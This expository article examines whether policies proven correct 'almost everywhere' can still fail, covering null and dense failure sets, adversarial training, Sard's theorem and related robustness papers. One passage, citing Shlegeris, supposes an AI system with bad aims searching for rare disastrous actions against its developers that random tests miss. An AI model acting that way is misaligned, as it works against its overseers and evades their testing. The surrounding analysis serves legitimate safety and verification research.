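# Can a Learned Policy That Is Correct Almost Everywhere Still Fail?

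## What it means for a policy to be correct almost everywhere

In machine learning and control theory, a *policy* is a function from inputs or states to outputs or actions. A program that reads a camera image and returns a steering angle is a policy, and so is an image classifier, which takes one image and returns one label. Engineers usually obtain a policy by training a neural network on data, and they want assurance that it meets a stated requirement, such as keeping the car in its lane or returning the right label. Many theorems guarantee that a policy is correct "almost everywhere". This term comes from measure theory, the branch of mathematics that assigns sizes to sets, and means that any exceptions form a set of size zero.

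A set of size zero can still have members. Suppose a policy controls a valve that must stay closed. The policy reads a pressure x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and keeps the valve closed when x is irrational but opens it when x is rational (a fraction of whole numbers). If a tester draws pressures uniformly at random, with unlimited precision, then with probability one even a billion draws will all be irrational and every test will pass. Yet the valve opens at x = 1/2. Nobody would train such a policy, and no computer could run it, because computer arithmetic has only finitely many numbers and all of them are rational. But the policy meets the definition of correct almost everywhere, so the definition alone cannot exclude it.

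The question is when such a guarantee rules out failure on every input, and when it leaves failures that a person or search program could find.

### Null sets, dense and otherwise

The *failure set* F of a policy is the set of inputs on which its output violates the requirement. For the valve, F consists of the rational numbers in [0,1]. A *measure* μ assigns sizes to sets so that the size of a union of countably many non-overlapping sets is the sum of their sizes. Lebesgue measure is length on the line, area in the plane, volume in space, and so on in higher dimensions. A probability distribution is a measure that gives the whole space size one. A *null set* is a set of measure zero, and "almost everywhere" means on every input outside some null set. For Lebesgue measure, Hunter's lecture notes *Lebesgue Measure on Rn* give a working definition: a set is null if, for every positive number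 η, countably many boxes of total volume below η cover it.

The rationals in [0,1] meet this condition. List them by denominator: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on, so that every fraction turns up at some finite place. Choose η. Cover the first number by an interval of length η/2, the second by one of length η/4, and the n-th by one of length η/2ⁿ. The lengths add up to

η/2 + η/4 + η/8 + … = η,

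and where intervals overlap they cover less than that. Since η can be as small as one likes, the rationals have measure zero. The argument works for any set whose members one can list. Lebl's textbook chapter *Outer measure and null sets* uses it for points with rational coordinates in any number of dimensions.

The rationals are also *dense*, meaning that every point of the line has rationals arbitrarily close to it. If a < b and q is a whole number larger than 1/(b − a), the multiples of 1/q are less than b − a apart, so one of them lies between a and b. Every pressure at which the valve policy behaves correctly therefore has a failure within a millionth of it, or within any smaller distance.

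With η = 0.001, the covering intervals contain every rational in [0,1] and still leave at least 99.9 per cent of [0,1] uncovered. Yet the uncovered part contains no interval, however short, because any interval would contain a rational. The proof needs infinitely many covering intervals because, as Hunter points out, if finitely many intervals cover these rationals, their lengths sum to at least one. An engineer who tried to protect the valve with a finite list of forbidden pressure ranges would therefore have to forbid practically everything.

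A policy that reads two numbers, x and y, and fails exactly when y = 0 also has a null failure set. Any finite stretch of that line fits inside a rectangle of arbitrarily small area, so it has area zero, and the whole line is a countable union of such stretches. The line has more points than there are rationals, since no list can contain them all. But it is *nowhere dense*, meaning that every ball (in the plane, every disc) contains a smaller ball free of failures. An input with y = 0.2 is 0.2 away from the nearest failure, whereas under the valve policy every input has failures arbitrarily close to it.

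So "the failure set has measure zero" covers two very different situations for someone who wants to keep a margin from failure. The rational numbers are a relevant example because Szegedy and colleagues compared the adversarial inputs of image classifiers to them in 2013.

A nowhere dense set can also be large. If the covering intervals above omit their endpoints, the uncovered 99.9 per cent of [0,1] is nowhere dense, because any interval contains a rational and the cover has removed a small interval around that rational. A policy that failed on exactly this uncovered set would fail nearly every random test, even though every input would be close to a patch of correct behaviour. Showing that a failure set is small therefore does not show that it is nowhere dense, or vice versa, without a further premise.

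Such premises can be stated with two more terms. A set is *open* if it contains a small ball around each of its points, like the interval from 0 to 1 without its endpoints. A measure has *full support* if it gives positive weight to every non-empty open set. Lebesgue measure and the normal distribution both have full support. The distribution of a random draw from a fixed file of ten thousand test images does not, because most small balls in the space of images contain none of them. The rationals and the line in the plane can be null under Lebesgue measure without being empty because neither set is open.

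### Two guarantees and two kinds of maximum

The two guarantees at issue look alike on paper:

- μ(F) = 0: the failure set has measure zero.
- F = ∅: the failure set is empty.

An empty failure set F has measure zero under every measure. But μ(F) = 0 for a particular μ does not by itself show that F is empty, partly because F can have positive measure under a different μ. For example, a tester who types in pressures by hand, to two decimal places, is using a distribution that puts all its weight on rationals, and the same valve policy's failure set has measure one under that distribution. A guarantee that held under every probability distribution would require F to be empty, because it would have to hold under those that put all their weight on a single point.

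The same gap appears when we measure failure with a loss that is 1 where a policy fails and 0 elsewhere. The *supremum* of the loss is the smallest number that the loss never exceeds. The *essential supremum* is the smallest number that the loss exceeds only on a null set. For a policy on [0,1] that fails only at x = 1/2, the supremum is 1 and the essential supremum is 0. The valve policy fails at infinitely many points, but its supremum is also 1 and its essential supremum is also 0.

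The difference between the supremum and the essential supremum also appears in training methods. Ordinary training minimises the loss averaged over the data. Adversarial training finds the permitted perturbation around each data point that makes the loss largest, and minimises the average of those largest losses, so it uses a supremum. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) compares these objectives with earlier compromises that have an adjustable setting running from the average towards the worst case. Robey and colleagues observe that the far end of that setting is the essential supremum, not the supremum used in adversarial training. They call it "a weaker adversary", since it ignores high losses that occur only on a null set of perturbations. They add that for a rich enough class of classifiers the two objectives can have the same best attainable value.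 This result concerns the optimum over the whole class, so the two objectives can still differ for a particular trained network.

Their own proposal ignores more. It disregards the worst perturbations, up to a fixed fraction ρ of the total. If the loss is 1 on an interval of length 0.005 and 0 on the rest of [0,1], the supremum and the essential supremum are both 1, while the version with ρ = 0.01 is 0. They argue that adversarial training often gives up too much accuracy on ordinary inputs to guard against a few rare perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their method beat every baseline by six percentage points on robustness to 99 per cent of perturbations. That seems a reasonable standard for a camera with a noisy sensor. It offers much less protection against someone who chooses the perturbation, because that person can search the remaining 1 per cent.

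### What the "almost" ranges over

In theorems about learned policies, "almost" can refer to at least four different things, not all of which are inputs. The distinction matters because an adversary can exploit an exception only by controlling whatever "almost" refers to.

| "Almost every" … | Example | What an adversary must control |
|---|---|---|
| input | A classifier labels almost every image correctly. | the image |
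| course of random events during a run | From every starting position, a walking robot under random pushes stays upright with probability one. | the pushes |
| setting of the policy's parameters | For almost every choice of a network's weights, no weight is exactly zero. | the weights, or the training that produces them |
| threshold or target value | For almost every threshold c, the inputs at which a smooth score equals c form a smooth surface or none at all (by Sard's theorem). | the threshold |

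The robot's guarantee is *almost sure*, meaning that it holds with probability one. It covers every starting position, and in that respect it is stronger than the classifier's guarantee, which excludes some images. But it excludes certain sequences of pushes, which are possible but have probability zero, like a fair coin landing heads forever. Someone who can push the robot might be able to exploit these exceptions, but someone who can only choose where it starts cannot.

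The example about weights relies on Lebl's proof that the points at which one chosen coordinate equals a fixed constant form a null set. Yet engineers who prune a network to make it smaller set many of its weights to exactly zero. Training and pruning do not draw weights at random from a smooth distribution, so anyone who applies a theorem about almost every weight setting to an actual network needs a reason to think its weights are not among the exceptions.

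Buck Shlegeris makes a related distinction in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, does not select for harm, so on his account the risk from dangerous weight settings depends on how common they are among the settings that training might reach. But when an AI system with bad aims, or a human attacker, is choosing actions against the developers, it looks for the disastrous ones, so these can be a serious danger even if they are a small fraction of the possible actions.

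### Why random tests and deliberate search find different things

If p = μ(F) is the probability that one random input makes the policy fail, then N independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. When p = 0, this probability is 1 for every N, so no amount of random testing can distinguish a policy with a null failure set from one with an empty failure set. A single failed test shows that F is nonempty, but a run of passes doesn't show what happens at untested inputs. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio wants the law to require tests for bad behaviour but considers them insufficient because they can detect it but not rule it out.

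Testing can also miss a positive p. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical model that behaves catastrophically only when twenty internal features are active at once, each of which is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, p is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, and billions of samples would almost certainly contain no failures. A tester could not distinguish such failures from a null set, but a proof that p = 0 would rule them out.

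*Average-case performance* is the expected loss over a distribution of inputs, and *worst-case performance* is the loss on the worst input. A set of failures with probability zero adds nothing to the average, no matter how bad the failures are. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, describes when relying on the average is acceptable. If the stakes of each individual action are always small, developers can train on the decisions that actually arise and focus on the average case, because further training can correct the system before anything irreversible happens. This argument applies to a poor film recommendation, but not to an action that does irreversible damage the first time.

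*Adversarial search* examines a policy's worst-case performance by using optimisation or reasoning to choose inputs that will make it fail. An input found this way is an *adversarial input*, and it usually lies close to one that the policy handles correctly. Scott Garrabrant's essay *Optimization Amplifies* uses a toy calculation to show how much search can change the odds. A draw from the standard normal distribution has about a 0.003 per cent chance of exceeding 4 (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006 per cent also counts draws below −4). If someone makes a million draws and keeps the largest, it will almost certainly exceed 4, because about 32 of the million should.

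However, drawing inputs at random and keeping the worst will, with probability one, never find a member of a null set, however many are drawn, because each draw has zero probability of hitting one. Whoever tried x = 1/2 on the valve picked that input for a reason, and a program can do the same by solving an equation. Suppose a classifier misbehaves where its scores for two labels are exactly equal, and the scores vary continuously. The program can start with one input on each side of the tie, test the midpoint, keep the half in which the higher-scoring label changes, and repeat. Forty halvings locate a tie to within a trillionth of the starting distance, although a random draw would typically have no chance of hitting one. Whether an input that close causes a failure depends on how the policy behaves near the tie.

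The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team, a group whose job is to make a system misbehave, as another distribution D over inputs, and asking how likely a failure is under D. Random testing and adversarial search then differ in the measure they use. A proof that F is null under the developers' measure μ carries over to the red team if every set that is null under μ is also null under D, a relation called absolute continuity. When μ is Lebesgue measure, adding a little Gaussian noise to known inputs yields such a D, but solving for the exact point of a tie does not.

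## When correctness almost everywhere implies correctness everywhere

The valve policy can fail on a null set because there are inputs arbitrarily close to each failure where it behaves correctly. Many policies cannot fail only on a null set. If a continuous controller overheats a motor at one input, it also does so at every input close enough to that one, and those inputs have positive weight under any measure with full support. So if such a controller is correct almost everywhere, it is correct everywhere.

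### The theorem and its proof

If a measure μ has full support and F is an open set with μ(F) = 0, then F is empty.

1. Suppose F has a member x. Because F is open, it contains a ball B around x.
2. Because μ has full support, μ(B) > 0.
3. Because F contains B, μ(F) ≥ μ(B) > 0. This contradicts μ(F) = 0, so F has no members.

To apply this to a policy, let h(x) be the harm that results when the policy acts on input x, and let failure mean that h(x) exceeds a limit c. Suppose h is continuous, as it is when the policy's output is continuous and harm depends continuously on input and output. At a failing input x₀, the harm is c + δ for some δ > 0. By continuity, the harm changes by less than δ within some radius r of x₀, so every input in that radius also fails. F is therefore open, or open relative to the box if the inputs fill a box. Neural networks built from weighted sums and the usual activation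 functions are continuous, so the theorem covers a network that returns a steering angle.

The argument also covers policies that act repeatedly. If the next state depends continuously on the current one and nothing is random, the harm at each step is a continuous function of the starting state. The starting states that lead to excessive harm at a given step therefore form an open set, and the union of these sets over all steps is open even if the run never ends. So a guarantee for almost every starting state holds for all of them.

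The same argument shows that the supremum and essential supremum of a continuous loss are equal under a measure with full support. For any number t below the supremum, the inputs with loss above t form a non-empty open set. That set has positive measure, so the essential supremum cannot be below t. The two values differed in the earlier examples because the loss, which was 1 on failures and 0 elsewhere, was discontinuous.

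Under the theorem, a single failure implies a set of failures with positive probability, but that probability can be extremely small. Suppose inputs are uniform on a box with d coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and harm changes by at most L for each unit of change in the coordinate that changes most. A failure that exceeds the limit by δ then lies in a set of failures of volume at least rᵈ, where r = δ/L (if r is at most 1). With r = 0.01 and one coordinate, this bound is 1 per cent of the inputs. With 784 coordinates, as in a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, it is 10⁻¹⁵⁶⁸. So even for a continuous policy, the premise μ(F) = 0 has to be proved and cannot be inferred from passed tests.

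### Policies that jump

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe a classifier that violates the continuity premise at every point. It is supposed to tell positive numbers from negative ones, and it classifies every irrational number correctly and every nonzero rational number incorrectly.

A classifier's *ordinary risk* is the probability that it mislabels a random input. Here it is 0 whenever the input has a probability density, because the rationals then have probability 0. The *adversarial risk* at size ε is the probability that, within ε of a random input, there is a point that the classifier labels differently from the input's correct label. For any x > 0, there is a rational number between x and x + ε, which the classifier labels negative. For any x < 0, there is a rational number between x − ε and x, which it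 labels positive. The adversarial risk is therefore 1 for every ε > 0. These perturbations never cross zero, so the correct label stays the same. On a computer, the classifier would also fail ordinary tests, because all the computer's numbers are rational.

Tanay and Griffin built this example to illustrate the suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial inputs are very improbable but dense, like the rational numbers. They asked why a deep network would learn such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed to the high non-linearity of deep networks but hadn't given a mechanism.

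Suppose a network computes a continuous score for each label, and at some input a wrong label scores strictly higher than the right one. If the right label is the same for all nearby inputs, the network is wrong throughout a small ball around that input. The set of such mistakes therefore has positive volume, unlike the set of rationals.

Small pockets of mistakes could still be dense, as the short intervals covering the rationals are, but not in the common networks that use the rectifier max(0, z) as their activation function. Such a network is linear on each of finitely many polyhedral pieces of the input space. Within a polyhedral region where the right label is constant, its strict mistakes therefore form a finite union of polyhedra. If that union came arbitrarily close to every point of the region, it would fill the region except for some boundaries of zero volume. So if the network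 makes mistakes on only a small part of the region, they cannot be dense there, though every point may still be within some small fixed distance of a mistake.

Ordinary software can also introduce jumps. For example, a controller might divide by x − 0.5 and apply full throttle when the division is undefined, yet be safe at every other input. A proof of safety for almost every x would not cover this fallback, but a programmer reading the code would find it immediately.

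Correctness almost everywhere can imply correctness everywhere even when a policy is discontinuous. A decision tree whose tests all have the form "is this coordinate at most t?" divides the whole space into boxes that include their upper faces but not their lower ones, so every non-empty box has positive volume. If the tree is either right throughout each box or wrong throughout it, a null failure set must be empty, even though the tree's output jumps from box to box. The proof requires that every ball around a failure contain failures of positive total weight, and continuity is only one way to ensure this.

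### Failure by exact equality

A continuous policy can also fail on a null set if reaching the harm limit exactly counts as failure. Suppose the harm is h(x) = 1 − |x − 1/2| on [0,1] and must stay strictly below 1. The policy fails only at x = 1/2, where the harm equals 1. This failure set is a single point, which is not open, so the theorem does not apply.

This exception is mild, because the harm can reach c but never exceed it. If h is continuous and lies below c almost everywhere, the inputs with h(x) > c form an open null set, which is empty. An engineer who needs the harm to stay strictly below c can prove a slightly stricter limit c′ < c almost everywhere. By the theorem, the harm is then at most c′ everywhere, and so always below c.

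This problem can arise in classifiers when two scores are exactly equal and a tie-breaking rule determines the label. The tied inputs typically form a surface of zero volume, so a classifier that mislabels them can still be correct almost everywhere.

The data can also have ties, which are inputs at which both labels are equally likely. A classifier can label those inputs in any way without changing its ordinary risk. In *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) identify this freedom as a potential source of non-robustness. If the ties fill a whole region, a classifier could give one label to the rationals there and the other to the irrationals and still have the lowest possible ordinary risk.

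### Measures that miss part of the input space

The *support* of a measure is the set of points around which every ball has positive weight. For a measure without full support, the proof above shows that an open null set contains no point of the support, so the policy is correct on the support but can fail anywhere else.

This matters because real data may occupy only a thin part of the input space. Tanay and Griffin propose, as an alternative to the picture of dense pockets, that images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values. In their account, the boundary between two classes crosses this surface in the right place, but away from the surface it can tilt and lie very close to the data.

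Suppose the data are the points (x, 0), with x uniform between −1 and 1, and the correct label everywhere in the plane is the sign of x. A classifier that returns the sign of x + 100y is right on all the data, since y = 0 there. But moving the point (0.5, 0) down by slightly more than 0.005 changes the classifier's label. On the square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1, the classifier is wrong on 49.75 per cent of the area. This failure set is large and (leaving ties aside) open, but it has probability zero under the data distribution. The classifier is linear, so the failure does not come from a discontinuity or a complicated boundary.

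Training does little to correct such a tilt if the data hardly vary in the y direction. Tanay and Griffin show for linear classifiers that tilting the boundary along a direction of low variance can make adversarial inputs arbitrarily close without affecting performance. They also construct a case where this doesn't happen. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the noise and use the whole right half. Moving an image to the boundary turned its right half grey, so a person would also see it as halfway between the classes.

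Replacing a supremum with an essential supremum under the data distribution has the same problem. Bungert and colleagues put half the data at −1 with label 0 and half at 1 with label 1, and let an adversary move each input by up to ε, with ε between 1 and 2. The adversary can then move either data point to 0. Whatever label a classifier gives to 0, it is wrong for one of the two points, so the adversarial risk is at least 1/2. But the essential supremum depends only on the classifier's labels at −1 and 1, so a classifier with its threshold anywhere between them has risk 0 by that measure.

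### Text and other discrete inputs

Text is made of discrete symbols, so there are only countably many texts of finite length, and volume does not apply to them. The distance between two texts of the same length can be defined as the number of positions where they differ. A ball of radius 1/2 around a text then contains only that text, so every set of texts is open. A measure with full support therefore gives every text positive probability. Only the empty set is null under such a measure, so a policy that is correct almost everywhere is correct everywhere.

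In practice, testers rarely have a distribution with full support. A log of past prompts, for example, gives probability zero to every prompt outside it. Even with full support, a small failure probability can leave many failures. With a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of length 100, so a policy that fails with probability one in a billion under the uniform distribution fails on nearly 10⁴⁶¹ of them. An adversary might need to change only a few symbols of an ordinary text to reach one. *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) includes attacks that replace one character of a string among the perturbations to which its methods might extend.

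Language models, however, convert each symbol to a list of real numbers, where Lebesgue measure does make sense. But the lists that come from possible texts form a countable set, which has measure zero. A theorem about almost every list could therefore leave out every possible text. If the failure set is open, the theorem above rules out failure on every list, including those that come from texts.

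### Why null sets change adversarial risk

For a classifier with two labels, let A be the set of inputs that it labels 1. Its ordinary risk is the probability that an input with correct label 0 lies in A or an input with correct label 1 lies outside A. Adding or removing a set that is null under the data distribution does not change this risk. To obtain the adversarial risk, Awasthi and colleagues enlarge A to Aᵋ, the set of all inputs within ε of a member of A, and do the same with the complement of A before taking probabilities. Enlarging a single point produces a ball, and enlarging the rationals produces the whole line, so changing A by a null set can change the adversarial risk.

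Bungert and colleagues separate the two effects in an exact formula. The adversarial risk equals the ordinary risk plus the probability that an input is labeled correctly but lies within ε of an input given the other label. Changing the labels on a null set can change the second term but not the first.

Suppose inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the right label is the sign of the input, and ε = 0.1.

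| Where the classifier is wrong | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere, with 0 on the negative side | 0 | 0.1 |
| nowhere, with 0 on the positive side | 0 | 0.1 |
| only at −0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| between −0.501 and −0.499 | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| at every rational number | 0 | 1 |

Even the first classifier has an adversarial risk of 0.1, because an adversary can move inputs within 0.1 of zero to the other side. The correct label changes too when an input crosses zero, but adversarial risk is defined by the original input's label. Awasthi and colleagues note that no classifier that uses both labels can keep its label constant within a fixed radius of every input. The label of 0 doesn't affect the risk, since an adversary who can move an input to 0 can nearly always move it slightly past 0. But a mistake at −0.5 creates a new target surrounded by correctly classified inputs, and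 it raises the risk almost as much as a mistake on a short interval would.

This also makes the best classifier harder to find. To minimise ordinary risk, one can choose the more probable label for each input separately. Adversarial risk at one input depends on the labels of all inputs within ε, so Awasthi and colleagues have to compare whole sets. They prove that a classifier with the lowest possible adversarial risk exists if the inputs of at least one class have a probability density. They also show that in one such classifier, every input with label 1 lies in a ball of radius ε whose members all have label 1. Another optimal classifier has this property for the other label. An isolated mistake like the one at −0.5 violates the property, and removing such points from a class never increases the adversarial risk.

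### Equivalence, repair and relaxation

Theorists usually treat classifiers that agree almost everywhere as the same. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) replaces this convention because such classifiers can have different adversarial risks. Under Frank's definition, two optimal classifiers are "equivalent up to degeneracy" if every way of labeling the inputs where they disagree also gives an optimal classifier, as long as the set of inputs assigned to each label is Borel.

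One of Frank's examples shows that adversarial risk can also stay the same when labels change on a set of positive length. Inputs of the first class are uniform between −1/4 and 1/4 and make up a tenth of the data. Inputs of the second class are uniform over the rest of the interval from −1 to 1, and ε = 1/8. A classifier that is right on every input has an adversarial risk of 0.2, because of the inputs near the two boundaries. Giving every input the second label has a risk of only 0.1, which is optimal. Switching any inputs between −1/8 and 1/8 to the first label leaves this risk unchanged. An adversary can't move second-class inputs far enough to reach the switched ones, and can still move every first-class input, except possibly 0, to a point with the second label. An optimal classifier could therefore give one label to the rationals in this range and the other to the irrationals. Frank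 proves that in one dimension, when the data have densities, every optimal classifier is equivalent in this sense to one made of intervals longer than 2ε with gaps longer than 2ε.

Bungert and colleagues instead show how to repair a classifier. They choose a reference measure ν whose support covers everything an adversary can reach, for example the data distribution plus a normal distribution. If the ball of radius ε around a data point has label 1 almost everywhere, they give label 1 to the whole ball, and they do the same for label 0. These rules cannot conflict, because if a label-1 ball overlapped a label-0 ball, the overlap would contain a small ball of positive weight, and almost all of that small ball would have both labels. The open-set theorem is proved the same way. This argument works only for balls without their edges, because two balls with edges can touch at a single point,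 which may have no weight.

The repair changes labels only on a null set, and afterwards the supremum and essential supremum agree around every data point. If the data have a density on the whole line, the repaired rational-number classifier labels every positive number "positive" and every negative number "negative". This explains the remark by Robey and colleagues that the two objectives can have the same best value when the class of classifiers is rich enough. To be rich enough, the class has to include the repaired classifiers.

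Robey and colleagues instead relax the supremum to exclude a fraction ρ of perturbations. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) describes a similar relaxation in terms of a "lazy adversary", who draws perturbations at random instead of searching for the worst one. A classifier that does well on the relaxed measure can still fail under attack. Robey and colleagues tested theirs on CIFAR-10, where each pixel value could change by up to 8/255. It labelled 88.55 per cent of test images correctly under at least 99 per cent of sampled perturbations, but only 0.71 per cent when an attack searched for harmful perturbations of the same size. The best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison scored 82.90 per cent on the first measure and 50.02 per cent on the second.

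Their theory helps explain why even a small ρ makes such a difference. For linear classifiers on two normally distributed classes, they study the gap between the lowest attainable relaxed risk and the lowest ordinary risk. For any fixed ρ above 0 and up to 1/2, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of coordinates d grows, but at ρ = 0 it does not shrink. In a ball with many dimensions, nearly all the volume lies close to any plane through the centre, so a random perturbation hardly moves an input towards the decision boundary. Ignoring even a tiny fixed fraction of perturbations therefore removes most of the distance that an adversary could use.

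A relaxed objective can also ignore mistakes on the data themselves. In *It begins with a boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) point out that under the original proposal, a misclassified input adds nothing to the loss if most of its perturbations are classified correctly. They fix this by adding the loss at the unperturbed input. For a variant that is easier to optimise, they prove that under mild conditions, the best attainable risk converges to the best adversarial risk as the ignored fraction goes to zero. However, the classifiers that attain the variant's best risk need not converge to adversarially optimal ones.

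Their counterexample has three data points, for example at 0, 0.9 and 2.5 with ε = 1. The first two have label 0 and probabilities 2/5 and 1/5, and the third has label 1 and probability 2/5. Take the classifier that gives label 1 to all inputs within 1 of 2.5 and to the input 0.9. Its limiting relaxed risk is 1/5, the lowest possible. But an adversary can move the data point at 0 to 0.9, so its adversarial risk is 3/5, whereas a better classifier achieves 1/5. The relaxed risk does not count this error because a random perturbation of 0 has probability zero of landing exactly on 0.9, even though 0.9 is a data point. The problem disappears if the distribution of perturbations also gives positive probability to nearby data points.

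The same paper reports some CIFAR-10 images that were misclassified even though most of 100 random perturbations of each were classified correctly. For the vast majority of misclassified images, all 100 perturbations were misclassified too. Images of the first kind occurred even with the corrected objective, which Bungert and colleagues attribute to estimating that objective from samples.

### A null set that is topologically large

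In topology, a set is considered negligible if it is *meagre*, meaning that it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. The rationals are meagre as well as null, because they are countable and each single number is nowhere dense. But a null set need not be meagre, so a property that holds almost everywhere may not hold "generically", which in topology means everywhere outside a meagre set.

The earlier covering argument supplies a counterexample. For each whole number k, it gives a collection of open intervals that contains every rational and has total length at most 2⁻ᵏ. Let Uₖ be the union of those intervals, and let G be the set of numbers that belong to every Uₖ. G has measure at most 2⁻ᵏ for every k, so its measure is zero. But each Uₖ is open and contains all the rationals, so its complement is nowhere dense. The complement of G is the union of these complements, so it is meagre.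 The whole line is not meagre, by a theorem of René-Louis Baire, so G cannot be meagre either. G therefore contains more than the rationals, because any set whose members can be listed is meagre.

A policy that fails exactly on G is correct almost everywhere but fails at a generic input. If it instead fails everywhere except on G, it is correct at a generic input but fails with probability one on a random input with a density. Anyone who relies on a theorem about "typical" inputs therefore needs to know which notion its proof uses. Measure is the relevant notion for random noise, because a small random nudge with a density takes an input out of G with probability one. Smoothing methods exploit this effect. An adversary can exploit failures on either the rationals or G, because both sets have members within any distance of every input.

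G is also a counterexample to extending the open-set theorem to countable intersections of open sets. Runs that never end can have failure sets of this form. Suppose again that the next state depends continuously on the current one, and call a run a failure if, for every bound, the state exceeds it at some step. For each whole number k, the starting states whose runs exceed k at some step form an open set, and the failure set is the intersection of these sets. If the failure set is dense, it is also topologically large, but it can still be null. If the requirement is instead never to exceed one fixed bound, the failure set is open and the theorem applies.

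## What Sard's theorem says about failures

Many policies compute a score and act when it passes a threshold. A car might brake when s(x), its estimate of collision risk at input x, exceeds a threshold c. Even if s is smooth, the decision to brake jumps at the boundary, the set of inputs where s(x) = c. Sard's theorem describes this boundary for almost every c. Two preprints from 2025 draw much broader conclusions, neither of which follows from its argument. One uses a related theorem of Hassler Whitney's to argue that the failures of learned policies are dense. The other argues, without that theorem, that safe policies have measure zero.

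### The theorem and why it needs derivatives

Let f map n real inputs to m real outputs. A *critical point* of f is an input at which its derivative, an m-by-n matrix, has rank less than m. A *critical value* is the value of f at a critical point. For a single score (m = 1), the critical points are the inputs where every slope is zero, such as peaks, valley floors and mountain passes.

By Sard's theorem, the set of critical values of f has Lebesgue measure zero in the output space if f has at least max(n − m + 1, 1) continuous derivatives. Anthony Morse proved the case m = 1 in 1939, and Arthur Sard proved the general case in 1942.

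The theorem limits critical values, not critical points. Every input of a constant function is critical, but there is only one critical value.

The proof is short for a function with one input and one output. We choose any η > 0 and divide [0,1] into N equal intervals. Because the derivative is continuous, if N is large enough, the slope is below η in absolute value throughout every interval that contains a critical point. The function changes by at most η/N across each of these intervals. There are at most N of them, so the critical values have total length at most η.

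With n inputs there are Nⁿ small cubes instead of N intervals, so f must change much less across each one. Near a point where all derivatives up to order k vanish, f changes across a cube by much less than 1/Nᵏ. The total change across these cubes is then much less than Nⁿ⁻ᵏ, which goes to zero if k ≥ n. A separate step reduces the other critical points to a problem with fewer inputs. For a score computed from an image of 784 pixels, the theorem requires 784 continuous derivatives. Networks with sigmoid or tanh activations have derivatives of every order, so the theorem applies to them.

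### What a threshold policy gains

For almost every c, no input on the boundary s(x) = c is critical, so some slope of s is nonzero at each boundary input. By the implicit function theorem, the boundary is then a smooth surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, and so has zero volume. It is also nowhere dense. Because s is continuous, the boundary is closed, so if it were dense in a ball, it would contain the whole ball and so would have positive volume.

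For any continuous score, even one without derivatives, the boundary has zero volume and is nowhere dense for all but countably many thresholds c. This is because boundaries for different thresholds do not overlap, and only countably many non-overlapping sets can have positive volume. If the score is sufficiently smooth, Sard's theorem adds that the boundary is smooth for almost every c.

An exceptional threshold can have a very irregular boundary. *Higher derivatives of functions with given critical points and values* (2023) notes that any closed set is the zero set of some infinitely differentiable function. Removing open intervals of total length at most 0.001 that cover the rationals in [0,1] leaves a closed, nowhere dense set that fills at least 99.9 per cent of [0,1]. Let s be a smooth score that is zero on exactly this set and positive elsewhere. A policy that brakes when s(x) > 0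 brakes on at most 0.1 per cent of inputs, but there are braking inputs arbitrarily close to every input. If the policy instead brakes when s(x) > c, then for almost every c > 0 the boundary in [0,1] has only finitely many points.

Sard's theorem gives no reason to think that the policy is right on either side of the boundary. A policy that brakes when s(x) > c has the same boundary as one that brakes when s(x) < c, so the theorem applies equally to both. But if one is right at every input off the boundary, the other is wrong at all of them.

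Sard's theorem does help with failure by exact equality when it is applied to harm instead of a score. Suppose a smooth harm function h equals the limit c at a non-critical input in the interior of the input space. A small step uphill then raises h above c, so the inputs where h exceeds c have positive volume. In the interior, h can therefore reach c without exceeding it nearby only if c is a critical value, and by the theorem almost no c is.

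### Who chooses the threshold?

The exceptional thresholds can be dense. Let b be the smooth bump

b(t) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − 4t²)) for |t| < 1/2, and b(t) = 0 otherwise,

which has a single peak of height 1 at t = 0. List the rationals in [0,1] as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, and define

s(x) = q₁b(x − 1) + q₂b(x − 2) + q₃b(x − 3) + …

At most one term is nonzero at any x, so s is infinitely differentiable. It has a peak of height qₙ at x = n whenever qₙ is positive, and it is flat where it equals zero. Its critical values are exactly the rationals in [0,1].

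A threshold c drawn from a distribution with a density is exceptional with probability zero. But people tend to choose thresholds like 0, 0.5 or 0.95, which are all exceptional here, and an adversary who can edit the policy's settings could choose one on purpose. The damage depends on the threshold. At c = 0.5, a policy that brakes when s(x) ≥ c brakes at one isolated input, the top of the peak of height 0.5. At c = 0, the score equals the threshold at every negative x, so the tie-breaking rule determines the policy's action on half the line.

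This example needs an unbounded input space. Suppose instead that the inputs fill a closed, bounded box, like images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that s is smooth enough for Sard's theorem on a region containing the box. The critical points in the box then form a closed and bounded set, and so do their values. A closed set that is dense in an interval contains the whole interval, but the critical values form a null set by Sard's theorem, so they cannot contain an interval. The exceptional thresholds are therefore nowhere dense, and an engineer can always find an interval of good thresholds close to the intended one.

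### Whitney's example: too few derivatives

In 1935 Whitney constructed a continuously differentiable function on the plane that is not constant along a connected curve of critical points. It is like a path that climbs a hill even though the ground is level at every point along it. According to *Constructing Whitney sets via IFS with condensation* (2021), the curve has fractal dimension log 4/log 3, or about 1.26, and the function's values along it include a whole interval. The curve has to be jagged because, by a 1929 result of Whyburn's, the construction cannot work on a set in which any two points are joined by an arc of finite length.

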